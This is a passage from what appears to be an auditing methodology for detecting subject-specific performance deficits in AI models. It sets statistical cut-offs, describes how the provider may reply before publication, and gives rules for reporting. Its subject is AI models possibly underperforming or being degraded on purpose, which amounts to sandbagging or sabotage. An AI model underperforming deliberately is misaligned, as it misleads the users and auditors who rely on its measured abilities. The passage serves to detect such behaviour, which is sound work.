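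For a public finding, the auditor should require a deficit significantly above the 3-point tolerance margin on fresh questions. Without the margin, a subject can pass with a measured deficit of only 4.1 points. In the running example, where a subject has lost either 10 points or nothing, a subject with that deficit has less than a 1% chance of being degraded. A true loss of about 5 points would explain the result better than either. With the margin, the cut-off is 7.1 points, and a subject that only just passes has over a 99.9% chance of being degraded, which meets the 90% threshold.

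Before publishing, the auditor should show the provider the questions and answers for the confirmed subjects and set a deadline for a reply. The provider may be able to point to a grading error or an announced limit, such as the one on kernel work in Fable 5.2, but it shouldn't be able to veto the finding.

The auditor should report the size of the deficit with its interval, the baseline and the number of subjects scanned, and should not call the deficit sabotage without separate evidence of intent. The auditor should also publish the watch-list subjects that failed confirmation, with their new intervals, so that readers can see how often the first list was wrong.
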